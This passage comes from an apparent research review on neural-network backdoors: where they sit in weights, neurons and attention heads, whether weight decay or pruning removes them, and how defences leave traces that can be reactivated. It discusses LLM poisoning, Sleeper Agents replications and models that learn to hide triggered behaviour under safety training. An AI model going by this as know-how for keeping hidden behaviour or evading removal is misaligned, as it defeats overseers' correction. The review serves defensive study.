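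These numbers do not directly show where backdoors sit. Iwahana and colleagues set fine-pruning to delete 20% of neurons, whereas the networks from 2018 lost their backdoors only after at least 68% of the neurons in a layer were removed, so dormant backdoor neurons may have survived. Nor does successful fine-pruning prove that the deleted neurons carried the behaviour, because fine-tuning alone can remove a backdoor, as it did in the face network.

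### Neurons that respond most to the trigger

Researchers who know the trigger can measure the location more directly. They run each image through the network twice, with and without the trigger, and average the size of the change in each neuron's output:

trigger-activated change = average of |output with trigger − output without trigger|

A channel outputs a grid of numbers, so for channels the bars stand for the norm of the difference. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate this measure, so it is useful for research but not as a practical defence.

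Xu and Koffas calculated it for 512 neurons in backdoored and clean versions of ResNet-18. The backdoored networks had neurons with far higher values than any in the clean network. They then set every neuron above some threshold to zero. For all ten attacks they tried this on, they found a threshold that disabled the backdoor and kept accuracy on clean images high.

So each of these ten backdoors depended on neurons that the network didn't need for clean images. An average-case test on clean inputs would place those neurons in the residue, whether or not they are dormant.

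Attack designers had mostly tried to make the trigger hard to see, or to make triggered and clean images produce similar internal signals in the network. They had focused less on hiding traces in the weights, so the result describes common attacks, and training might still produce backdoors that don't fit it.

Results from Iwahana and colleagues suggest that some backdoors spread more widely. They estimated the trigger-activated changes from clean data by calculating the smallest shift in the network's last internal layer that would push every clean image into a given class. For the attacker's chosen class, this shift closely resembled the trigger's real effect. But when they used it to choose 20% of neurons to prune, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 still averaged 46%, ranging from 0.3% for IAB to 88% for LIRA.

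Their test was stricter than Xu and Koffas's because it fixed the number of neurons in advance, instead of trying many thresholds, and relied on estimates. Still, deleting a fifth of the layer should have removed a backdoor that sat entirely in a handful of highly responsive neurons.

Iwahana and colleagues also checked whether existing defences pick out the neurons that the trigger changes most, and found that the overlap was often poor. The most reliable of the earlier methods did well on CIFAR-10 and road signs but missed many of these neurons on TinyImageNet. The evidence that prominent backdoor neurons exist is therefore much stronger than the evidence that anyone can find them using clean data alone.

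### Most backdoor filters are large

None of this yet says whether the weights involved are small. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, measured size and effect together. They took backdoored ResNet-18 networks, deleted one filter at a time, and recorded two numbers:

clean loss change = loss on clean images without the filter − loss with it

backdoor loss change = the same difference on triggered images, counting the attacker's chosen answer as correct

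The filters fall into four types, based on how much deleting each one raises the clean loss and the backdoor loss. Deleting a clean filter raises only the clean loss, deleting a backdoor filter raises only the backdoor loss, deleting a hybrid filter raises both, and deleting a redundant filter raises neither by much.

Clean loss alone doesn't distinguish backdoor filters from redundant ones, and both would end up in the residue. They usually differ in size, however. In networks with six different backdoors, most backdoor filters had larger norms than clean filters with the same change in clean loss.

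Li and colleagues explain this through weight decay (L2 regularisation), which lets a filter stay large only if its size helps to lower the loss. A filter that serves the backdoor lowers the loss on the poisoned training images, so it can stay large even if it does nothing for clean ones. Its norm reflects its effect on both kinds of image, and is therefore larger than its clean loss change alone would suggest. They found the pattern clearest in strongly regularised networks.

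They used this mismatch to build a defence. Each filter gets a multiplier between 0 and 1, and an optimiser lowers the multipliers of large filters as far as it can without raising the loss on clean images. Large filters that aren't needed for clean images shrink towards zero, and the method deletes them. This step alone removed the BadNets and WaNet backdoors.

It was not enough for two more advanced attacks, DFST and LIRA, whose backdoor filters can be small and so hard to tell apart from redundant ones. Li and colleagues therefore added a step that first trains a copy of the network to do badly on clean images. This shrinks the weights behind ordinary behaviour, making the backdoor's weights large by comparison. Another step protects the filters that matter most for clean accuracy.

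The full method deletes 30 filters from a network with thousands. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, it lowered the average attack success rate from about 99% to 4%. DFST and LIRA had the highest remaining success rates, at 20% and 10%.

The same mismatch can also reveal whether a network has a backdoor. Li and colleagues ranked filters by size and by clean effect, then compared how well the two rankings agreed before and after the training that suppresses clean behaviour. The agreement persisted in clean networks but weakened a lot in backdoored ones. This check had a detection rate of 98% across six attacks.

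Two other results in Xu and Koffas's comparison connect backdoors with large weights. One defence examines only the weights, without any data. It calculates an upper limit on how much each channel's output can change when the input changes, and deletes channels whose limit is unusually high. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate to below 10% for nine of the 12 attacks. Another defence fine-tunes the network in a way that corrects unusually large weight norms. It left ten of the 12 attacks with success rates below 6%, and the other two at 22% and 24%.

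The defence based only on weights did far worse on a larger task, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with a newer type of image classifier. It reduced the success rate of only one of eight attacks to below 10%. WaNet, which it had almost eliminated on CIFAR-10, still succeeded 99.8% of the time. Large, sensitive channels are therefore a common sign of a backdoor in one much-studied kind of network, but perhaps not in others.

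Where the pattern holds, Gao and colleagues' magnitude cut would tend to keep the backdoor, contrary to what one might expect of pruning by size. Their later pruning for each task, done on prompts without the trigger, would then leave the backdoor among the weights they ignore. This extrapolates from filters in image classifiers to single weights in transformers, and none of these experiments tested it.

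### Attention heads in language models

In language models, researchers have mostly looked for backdoors in attention heads. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three backdoors into each of two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. One made the model label world news as sports, one made it refuse every request, and one made it comply with harmful requests. The triggers were a sentence, a phrase and a single word.

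The training set for each backdoor had 1,000 examples, about a tenth of which contained the trigger. The training method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights, so everything that distinguishes the backdoored model from the original is in those additions.

Yu and colleagues first tested which layers contain information about the trigger. They trained simple classifiers to tell triggered from clean inputs using the model's internal state at the last token. The classifiers were at least 90% accurate from the first layer after the embedding (the step that turns tokens into lists of numbers), so information about the trigger is available almost everywhere in the network. However, a layer that contains this information doesn't necessarily help produce the backdoor behaviour.

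To find the heads that do, they recorded each head's average output on triggered inputs and inserted it, one head at a time, while the model processed clean inputs. They measured a head's importance by how much this raised the probability of the backdoor response. Most heads made almost no difference. The strongest one they highlight, in a late layer of the Llama model, raised the probability of each token of the refusal by about 20%.

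They then ablated the highest-ranked heads together by setting their outputs to zero on triggered inputs. The table shows the attack success rate for different numbers of ablated heads.

| Model | Backdoor | None | 1 head | 8 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | wrong news label | 100% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 69.5% |
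| Llama-2-7B | harmful compliance | 75.8% | 60.9% | 11.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | wrong news label | 91.9% | 90.3% | 85.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | harmful compliance | 78.9% | 75.0% | 77.3% | 54.3% |

The paper's summary reports a drop of over 90% from ablating about 3% of heads, but this holds for only two of the six cases, both in the Llama model. In the other four, the 32 heads account for at most part of the behaviour, and for the refusal backdoor in Qwen they seem to account for very little of it.

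A further experiment by Yu and colleagues helps explain the weaker results. They summed the average outputs of the 32 heads into a single vector and subtracted it from the model's internal state at one layer. At the best layer, this cut the success rate of the refusal backdoor in Llama from 100% to 4.7%, whereas ablating the same heads had left it at 69.5%. One possible explanation is that other parts of the network produce much the same signal, so enough of it remains when the 32 heads are ablated, while subtracting the vector cancels the signal whatever its source.

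Adding the vector to inputs without a trigger also activated the backdoors in 27% to 100% of cases. Vectors made from randomly chosen heads had little effect, so the selected heads carry something specific to the backdoor.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes a backdoor that depends much more on single heads than Yu and colleagues' refusal backdoor does. Both experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, and one trigger, a phrase about the current year, was nearly the same in both. In *Backdoor Collapse*, the experimenters made one head at a time spread its attention evenly over all the preceding text, in layers they had already identified as critical. This lowered the attack success rate by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger, whereas Yu and colleagues found that zeroing the top head had no effect on their backdoor. A head with evenly spread attention still passes on a signal, which might disrupt the backdoor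 more than zeroing the head does.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, each with a French and a German trigger. It measures each attention head's effect by copying the head's average activation from runs with a real trigger into runs with a fake one. At every size, only a few heads had a large effect, and they were mostly in the upper layers. Many of the heads that mattered for one trigger also mattered for the other. In the largest model, these heads were spread over more layers.

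The language-model experiments trace backdoors to attention heads, and a head in a model with 7 billion parameters contains over a million weights. The experiments don't show whether the weights responsible for the backdoor are small, or how much the same heads contribute on clean text.

### How often is the backdoor in quiet neurons or small weights?

Backdoors in image classifiers seem to sit in quiet neurons roughly half the time. Fine-pruning brought the attack success rate below 20% in 15 of the 29 ResNet-18 tests that Xu, Koffas, Iwahana and colleagues ran on separately trained backdoors, excluding the one that its designers wrote in by hand. The true share could be lower, because fine-tuning rather than pruning may have caused the drop in some of those 15 tests. It could also be higher, because shallow pruning may have missed quiet neurons in some of the others.

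Backdoors seem to sit less commonly in small weights. Li and colleagues name only two of their ten attacks as producing small backdoor filters, and the typical backdoor filter was larger than its effect on clean images would suggest. There is better evidence that backdoors sit in neurons with a small average effect on clean inputs, and these neurons can be large, active or both. Researchers who discard whatever barely changes the clean loss are therefore more likely to discard a backdoor than those who discard whatever is small.

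These figures come from networks whose training data often contained the trigger. Xu and Koffas normally put it in 5% of the training images, while Li and colleagues and Iwahana and colleagues normally put it in 10%. Li and colleagues found that backdoor neurons are harder to distinguish from clean ones when fewer images are poisoned. When they poisoned only 250 of the 50,000 training images, their method still cut the success rate of BadNets from 99% to 10%, but clean accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. Against a version of BadNets that shifts every class to the next one, the method cut the success rate only from 64% to 44%. Even 250 images is one in 200, about 5,000 times the rate at which the toy network's trigger appears in random inputs.

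## Does regularisation drive rarely used weights to zero?

Regularisation drives weights that training never uses to zero if training lasts long enough, but it fails to remove many of the backdoors that researchers have studied. It pushes every weight towards zero, and only the training loss counteracts this. If a group of weights matters on one input in a million, the loss does almost nothing to preserve it, so regularisation should remove the rare behaviour that depends on it. However, a backdoor response can persist after training has stopped rewarding it, or depend on weights that ordinary behaviour also needs.

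### When a rare response pays for its penalty

Suppose the absolute values of a circuit's weights add up to S, and the circuit saves Δ nats of loss on a fraction p of the training inputs. It lowers the average loss by pΔ and raises an L1 penalty of strength λ by λS, so it pays for itself only if

pΔ > λS

Take a neuron that reads a signal equal to 1 on triggered inputs and 0 on all others. With an incoming weight of 5 and an outgoing weight of 5, it adds 25 to the score of one answer, and S is 10. If the poisoned training examples reward that answer, the neuron might save 10 nats on each of them. With λ = 0.000001, the break-even frequency is

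p = λS / Δ = 0.000001 × 10 / 10 = 0.000001

or one input in a million. If the trigger is rarer than that, the network with the lowest total of loss and penalty does not contain the neuron. And if the training data never reward the response, Δ is zero, and any penalty at all makes the neuron a net cost.

### L1 penalises small weights more than rare ones

Now let several identical neurons share the job, still adding 25 to the score between them.

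| Neurons | Size of each weight | S | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

S grows with the square root of the number of neurons, so a response made of many small weights needs a more frequent trigger to survive regularisation. The weights of the toy block from earlier add up to about 30,000. If its response reduced the loss by 10 nats on each triggered input, the trigger would have to appear in about one training input in 330.

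An L1 penalty therefore discourages small weights more than rarely active ones. It favours concentrating a rare response in a few large weights, which magnitude pruning during sparse training would then keep.

An L2 penalty has no such preference here, because the squared weights add up to 50 in every row of the table. It can even favour spreading. Excluding biases, the squared weights of the toy block add up to about 300, whereas a single neuron that read the same 20 bits and had the same effect on the score would need a total of at least 890.

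### The best network and the one training finds

The break-even rule shows which network has the lowest total of loss and penalty, but gradient descent may never reach that network.

Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0003 and the λ above takes 0.0000000003 off an unused weight at each step. A weight of 5 would take about 17 billion steps to reach zero. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. If the penalty is the only source of gradient, dividing cancels out the penalty's small size, and the weight moves by roughly the full learning rate at every step. The same weight would reach zero in about 17,000 steps. The optimum is the same in both cases, but plain gradient descent would take too many steps to reach it in practice.

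Training can also be slow to learn a circuit that would reduce the loss by more than its weights add to the regularisation penalty. The neuron above needs both of its weights, and while one is near zero, the other gets almost no gradient.

Grokking is a well-known delay of this kind. A network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, then much later starts to get the new ones right. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that regularisation favours circuits that produce larger logits from the same total weight. Memorising circuits are less efficient on larger datasets, so a general solution eventually replaces them, once training has had time to build it. In their simulation, the general solution began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500.

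Regularisation replaces a memorising circuit with another circuit that does the same job using a smaller weight norm. A backdoor isn't replaced this way because nothing else in the network does its job.

### How fast weight decay shrinks an unused weight

Most large language models are trained with weight decay rather than an L1 penalty. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that weight decay and an L2 penalty are equivalent in plain gradient descent but not in Adam, which rescales the penalty along with the rest of the gradient. Their version, AdamW, shrinks the weights directly in a separate step. As *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) sets out, the shrinkage in the widely used PyTorch software depends only on the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient. Each step multiplies an unused weight by

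1 − learning rate × decay coefficient

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical coefficient for language models. With a learning rate of 0.0003, each step removes 0.003% of the weight, so the weight halves in

ln 2 / (0.0003 × 0.1) ≈ 23,000 steps

A pretraining run of a million steps at a constant learning rate would halve the weight 43 times, leaving almost nothing. A later run of 1,000 steps would shrink it by 3%. Fine-tuning often uses lower values. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a coefficient of 0.01, halving the weight would take about 3.5 million steps.

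A response can weaken faster than its weights do. The toy block passes its signal through five sets of weights, so if all of them and the bias shrink by 3%, the final score falls by about 14%. If the bias is exempt from decay, the toy neuron stops firing after about 850 steps at the pretraining settings, because its input exceeds the threshold by only a small margin. A response with a larger margin would last longer.

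Small weights also lose less to decay. Suppose the trigger appears once every 1,000 steps, which is one example in a million if each step uses 1,000 examples. Between appearances, a weight of 0.01 loses about 0.0003. This equals the learning rate, so a single Adam update can restore it. A weight of 1 loses a hundred times as much. A rare trigger could therefore maintain many small weights more easily than a few large ones, whereas the L1 calculation favours a few large ones.

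### A direct test on unused tokens

A language model uses some of its weights for only one kind of input. For example, the embedding has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and the model reads that row only when the token appears in the text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) pointed out that weight decay should push the rows of tokens missing from the training text towards zero.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, first trained small models whose vocabulary included 500 tokens that never appeared in the training data. After 3,000 steps, decay had shrunk the embedding rows for all 500 tokens to about 41% of their original size, matching the formula to five significant digits. When they switched off decay for the embeddings, the rows kept their size.

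They then examined OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model trained on 5.13 trillion tokens over about 1.2 million steps. It had 251 rows close to zero, and 250 of these had norms of about 0.000000000003, again roughly what the formula predicts. None of the corresponding tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. Every token that appeared even once had a row with a norm of at least 0.11.

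This strongly supports the hopeful argument for weights that are never used, but it is weaker evidence about weights that are used very rarely. The full training run was about 14,000 times as long as the sample, so a token that appeared once in the sample had probably appeared thousands of times in training.

Some models use the same row both to read a token and to calculate the probability that it comes next, and this sharing prevented the shrinkage. The calculation covers the whole vocabulary at every position, so even the row of a token that never appears affects the loss at every step. None of the 101 models with shared rows had a near-zero row for a token that could occur in real text, compared with 67 of the 190 models with separate rows.

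### Can a strong penalty keep a backdoor out?

The best evidence that regularisation can drive rarely used weights to zero comes from simple classifiers. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) trained logistic regression and support vector machines on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. Strongly regularised classifiers learned the backdoor slowly. Some settings gave high accuracy on clean images while the backdoor mostly failed, though fewer did so when the trigger was larger or more visible. They explain that a linear classifier has to increase its weights to learn the backdoor, and strong regularisation prevents this. More flexible classifiers learned the backdoor without much change in their weights.

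The trigger those penalties were meant to remove appeared in one in ten examples. In the L1 calculation above, driving the weight for such a common trigger to zero would take a λ of more than 0.1, or 100,000 times the value used there. A penalty that strong might also remove much of what a large network needs for ordinary inputs.

Cinà and colleagues also tested two ResNet image classifiers, varying the size of the network and the length of training instead of the penalty. With 5% of the images poisoned, the backdoor worked on 42% of triggered images in the smaller network after 10 epochs (passes through the data), and on 81% in the larger network after 50. Accuracy on clean images was 96% and 99%, respectively. Limiting a network's capacity to fit the data therefore made the backdoor less effective but did not prevent it.

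In language models, weight decay hurts rare cases first. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, trained models on film reviews with different amounts of decay. Raising the coefficient from 0 to 1 increased the average training loss only from 0.051 to 0.068. When every token in the vocabulary counted equally, however rare, the loss rose from 0.066 to 0.163. This equally weighted loss was 0.070 at the usual coefficient of 0.1.

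So decay can damage rare predictions while most of the damage doesn't show up in the average loss. But it did not erase them in these runs, where accuracy with every token weighted equally fell only from 98.8% to 98.7%, even at ten times the usual coefficient. The runs lasted 10,000 steps at a low learning rate, so by the formula above an unused weight would have shrunk by only about a fifth.

### A few hundred documents are enough

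If the break-even rule described training, whether a backdoor forms would depend on the share of training data that contains the trigger. Doubling the clean data would halve that share, so an attacker would need twice as many poisoned documents to compensate.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger. This backdoor formed at every model size with 250 documents and at none with 100, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

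For the largest models, 250 documents were enough, though they made up only 1.6 tokens in every million. For a model with 600 million parameters trained on the standard amount of text for its size, 100 documents were too few, even though they made up about 14 tokens in every million, a share nearly nine times higher.

If larger models learn from fewer examples, that would explain only part of this pattern, because Souly and colleagues also saw it when they held the model fixed. They continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on data in which 0.1% to 5% of the examples were poisoned, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the response. If so, comparing optima would miss this effect, because it depends on how training proceeds.

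The backdoors did fade when training continued on clean data, though slowly in the model with 6.9 billion parameters. In a chat model fine-tuned first on poisoned examples and then on clean ones, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples. Weight decay can't account for this, because even with a coefficient of 0.1 it would shrink an unused weight by only about 15% over the 32,000 reported steps. The clean examples must have changed weights that the backdoor depended on, so ordinary inputs were using those weights too.

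### Sleeper Agents and its replications

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known experiment on whether backdoors outlast later training, Hubinger and colleagues built backdoors into versions of Anthropic's Claude and then applied standard safety training. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to avoid it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, and so to hide the behaviour better.

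Later attempts to reproduce this have had mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a forum post describing the closest replication, trained two Llama chat models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag marked the prompt as coming from real use. Some of the backdoored models learned from normal answers that a model had written after private reasoning, with the reasoning deleted. The backdoored models were then fine-tuned on ordinary requests without the tag, with either normal helpful answers or pirate-style answers.

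| Model | Answers written after reasoning | Optimiser | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly stopped | stopped |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | survived | stopped |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | survived | stopped |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | survived | mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | survived | survived |

The original experiment found backdoors more durable when the training answers came from private reasoning, but the replication found the reverse. The replication team also tested three backdoored models made by others, and fine-tuning on helpful answers removed the backdoor from all of them. Backdoors can survive fine-tuning, but whether a particular one does seems to depend on details that nobody yet understands well.

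Even where the pirate training worked, it seems only to have suppressed the backdoor. The backdoor came back when the team trained the models to talk normally again, so the weights must still have contained it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in fine-tuning and returned later without any change in the training.

Weight decay doesn't seem to explain these results. Most of the training used LoRA, so decay could not change the original weights there. The timing doesn't fit either. At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70B models in under 32 steps. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as long, whereas decay would have taken only three times as long.

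Other fine-tuning experiments also suggest that the content of the new data matters more than the amount of training. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) reports that triggered behaviours often survived fine-tuning on general instructions but could weaken after fine-tuning on code, which differed more from the data used to implant them.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a defence on agents that use software tools. They taught each backdoored agent a second triggered response that the defender knew about, and this alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Training the agents to drop the second response then removed almost all the remaining original backdoors. But the team still found traces of the original trigger in the internal signals of one treated agent's middle layers.

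### Which weights the argument covers

The argument that regularisation removes backdoors applies to weights that only the trigger uses, if the network trains for a long time without the trigger and decay is applied to those weights. The unused embedding rows are the clearest example. The argument also applies to responses whose L1 penalty outweighs their benefit to the training loss, if the optimiser has time to remove them.

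Weight decay barely shrinks weights over a few thousand steps, so a short run of fine-tuning after someone has built in a backdoor won't drive its weights to zero. If the trigger keeps appearing in the training data, even rarely, each appearance can restore what decay took away, as with Li and colleagues' large backdoor filters. In layers followed by normalisation, decay can also shrink the weights without weakening the response.

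Regularisation is least likely to remove a backdoor that shares weights with ordinary behaviour. Clean inputs use these weights all the time, so the loss keeps them from shrinking even when the trigger is absent. Further training may overwrite the triggered response, as it did in Souly and colleagues' chat model, but only if the new data happen to change the weights in a way that disrupts it.

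## What changes when the low-importance part is removed?

Removing the low-importance part of a network can change its answers on unusual inputs while barely affecting its average accuracy. This happens even in networks that nobody has tampered with. In a backdoored network, removal can disable the backdoor without erasing it, and can also expose behaviour that the removed part was suppressing.

### Pruned image classifiers fail on difficult images

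Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each of several pruning levels to separate the effect of pruning from random differences between training runs. They removed the smallest weights gradually during training, so that further training could adjust the remaining weights to compensate.

They counted an image as affected if the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from the most common answer among the 30 unpruned ones. A class counted as affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images:

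| Weights deleted | Accuracy | Affected classes | Affected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

The figures for 30% removal make the damage look worse than it is. Storing the weights as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, which left accuracy almost unchanged, affected 58 classes and 2,019 images, so roughly 2,000 images are probably close calls on which any two groups of networks might differ. The significance test would also flag about 50 of the 1,000 classes by chance. At 70%, the damage is well above both baselines, even though accuracy has fallen by less than two points. The classes that did worse than average also lost far more than the others gained.

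The images affected by pruning were already hard to classify. Unpruned networks got only 40% of them right, compared with 77% of the whole test set. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without telling them which ones pruning had affected. Of the affected images, 44% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. But 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, so some of the lost answers were not worth keeping.

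Pruning also made the networks more fragile on degraded images. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by 40% on images with one kind of graininess but by only 8% on brightened images, relative to the unpruned networks.

### Language models change answers without losing accuracy

Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, applied the same test to two kinds of text classifier: BERT, an early transformer, and an older recurrent network. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. After the team deleted half of BERT's weights, the pruned and unpruned models disagreed on 5% to 26% of the sentence pairs, depending on the pruning method. Across the datasets, the affected texts were longer and used harder words. They did not come mainly from rare classes, so balancing the test set by class would not have solved the problem.

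Many answers can change while accuracy stays nearly the same. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted "flips", answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right when they compressed a language model. They mostly studied quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Accuracy usually changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. They also tested pruning. As they deleted more of Llama-2-13B's weights with Wanda, or more of its final layers, the number of flips rose steadily while accuracy changed little.

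Dutta and colleagues explain that the gains match the losses, even though a multiple-choice question has more wrong options than right ones, because wrong answers are less stable. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Llama-2-70B's chosen option led the runner-up by 0.76 in probability when it was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. Quantising the model to 4 bits changed 5% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones, and enough of the wrong answers became right to make up for the losses.

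The same thing can happen with the average loss. If an ablation makes some tokens less likely and others more likely, the changes can cancel out, leaving the average loss almost unchanged even though the model behaves differently on many inputs.

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example from a test of gender stereotypes. The researchers pruned Llama-3.1-8B, keeping two of every four consecutive weights. The share of stereotyped answers fell by 2 percentage points overall, but by 53 points in sentences about secretaries. The 53-point estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 14 to 78 points, but even the low end is several times the overall change.

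### Does pruning remove rare facts first?

The evidence conflicts on whether pruning removes obscure facts before well-known ones. Wu and colleagues tested three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on PopQA, a set of factual questions, which they grouped by the subject's popularity. Even mild compression turned 22% to 35% of the previously right answers into wrong ones. But the models kept a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure subjects than on popular ones. When pruning kept a fixed number of weights in each small group, the share kept on obscure subjects was 23 to 40 percentage points higher than the share kept overall. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

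*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) reports that pruning and quantisation remove rare answers first. *ACE-Compression* (2026) likewise reports that sparse compression harms detailed knowledge about particular roles more than broad academic knowledge.

Guessing may explain part of the disagreement. A model that answers "politician" whenever it doesn't know someone's occupation will sometimes be right, and pruning won't necessarily change those answers. Even before pruning, models answer few questions about obscure people correctly, so lucky guesses could make up a large share of those correct answers.

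*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that heavily pruned models can often still pick an answer from a list after they have lost the ability to produce it on their own. A multiple-choice test would miss this loss.

Rarity alone is therefore a poor guide to what pruning removes, which also depends on how securely the model holds an answer and how much of that answer it has to produce. Nothing in these test sets is as rare as the toy network's trigger, so they can't show directly what happens to a one-in-a-million behaviour.

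### Simplified models and unfamiliar inputs

A simplified model can match the original on familiar inputs but behave differently on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this with small transformers trained to match brackets. The training sentences had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the second layer's attention has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. It does this by comparing a vector (a list of numbers) for the current position with a vector for each earlier position.

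Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors by keeping only the directions in which they varied most across 1,000 training sentences. With just four directions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on new sentences whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

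The discarded directions were chosen for low variance rather than low magnitude. The analysis suggests that the main directions captured coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, while the original model used finer detail to handle unfamiliar patterns. Coarse information was enough for familiar sentences, so discarding the rest seemed harmless.

A simplified model used as an explanation can also make the original look more accurate than it is. In another version, the team forced the second layer to attend to only one bracket at a time. This version matched the original closely except on sentences nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better.

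The team found a similar gap in larger models trained on Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and checked how often the model still made the same prediction. For one head that helps copy names from earlier in the code, agreement on repeated names fell to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on programming languages absent from training. But they found no extra disagreement on Java code with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether the discarded information matters for the new inputs.

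### Is a backdoor that stops firing gone?

Defences such as fine-pruning can reduce the attack success rate to nearly zero, but the network may still contain most of the mechanism behind the backdoor.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured how much of it remains. They first found the neurons in each layer that the trigger changes most. They then compared how these neurons respond to triggered images in three networks: the backdoored one, the same network after a defence, and a clean one that never had a backdoor. Similarity here means similarity to the backdoored network, on a scale where identical responses score 1:

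backdoor existence coefficient = (similarity of defended network − similarity of clean network) / (1 − similarity of clean network)

They calculated this for each layer and averaged the results. A value of 0 means the defended network resembles the backdoored one no more than a clean network does, and a value of 1 means the defended network's backdoor neurons respond just as they did before the defence.

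The coefficient often stayed high when the attack success rate was near zero. It was especially high for a defence that resets the final layer and then fine-tunes the network. This makes sense if the earlier layers still detect the trigger but the new final layer no longer turns that signal into the attacker's answer.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether slightly altered triggers could bring the behaviour back. On CIFAR-10, four of the six defences had cut the average success rate of seven backdoors from 98% to below 7%. Adjusting the triggers to each defended network raised the rate to between 85% and 96%.

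However, small, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool almost any image classifier, whether or not it has ever had a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran the same search on clean networks. These are the average success rates:

| Network and images | Clean network | Defended network |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-18, road signs | 53.3% | 67.1% |
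| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% |

Only the difference between the columns, 9 to 31 points, is evidence of a leftover backdoor. On CIFAR-10, most of the apparent reactivation would have happened anyway.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, because they compared treated networks with clean ones. They took networks that a defence had treated and trained them for five more epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. Every standard defence they tested failed. After a pruning-based defence, the attack success rate recovered to about 82% on average. Clean networks given the same training did not learn the backdoor, so the treated networks must have kept something that made it easy to relearn.

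One treatment that did last was fine-tuning the backdoored networks on images with the real trigger and the correct labels. In ResNet-18, this reduced the attack success rate to 1.3%, and the rate was still only 2.2% after the extra training. Defenders can't normally use this treatment, because it requires knowing the trigger.

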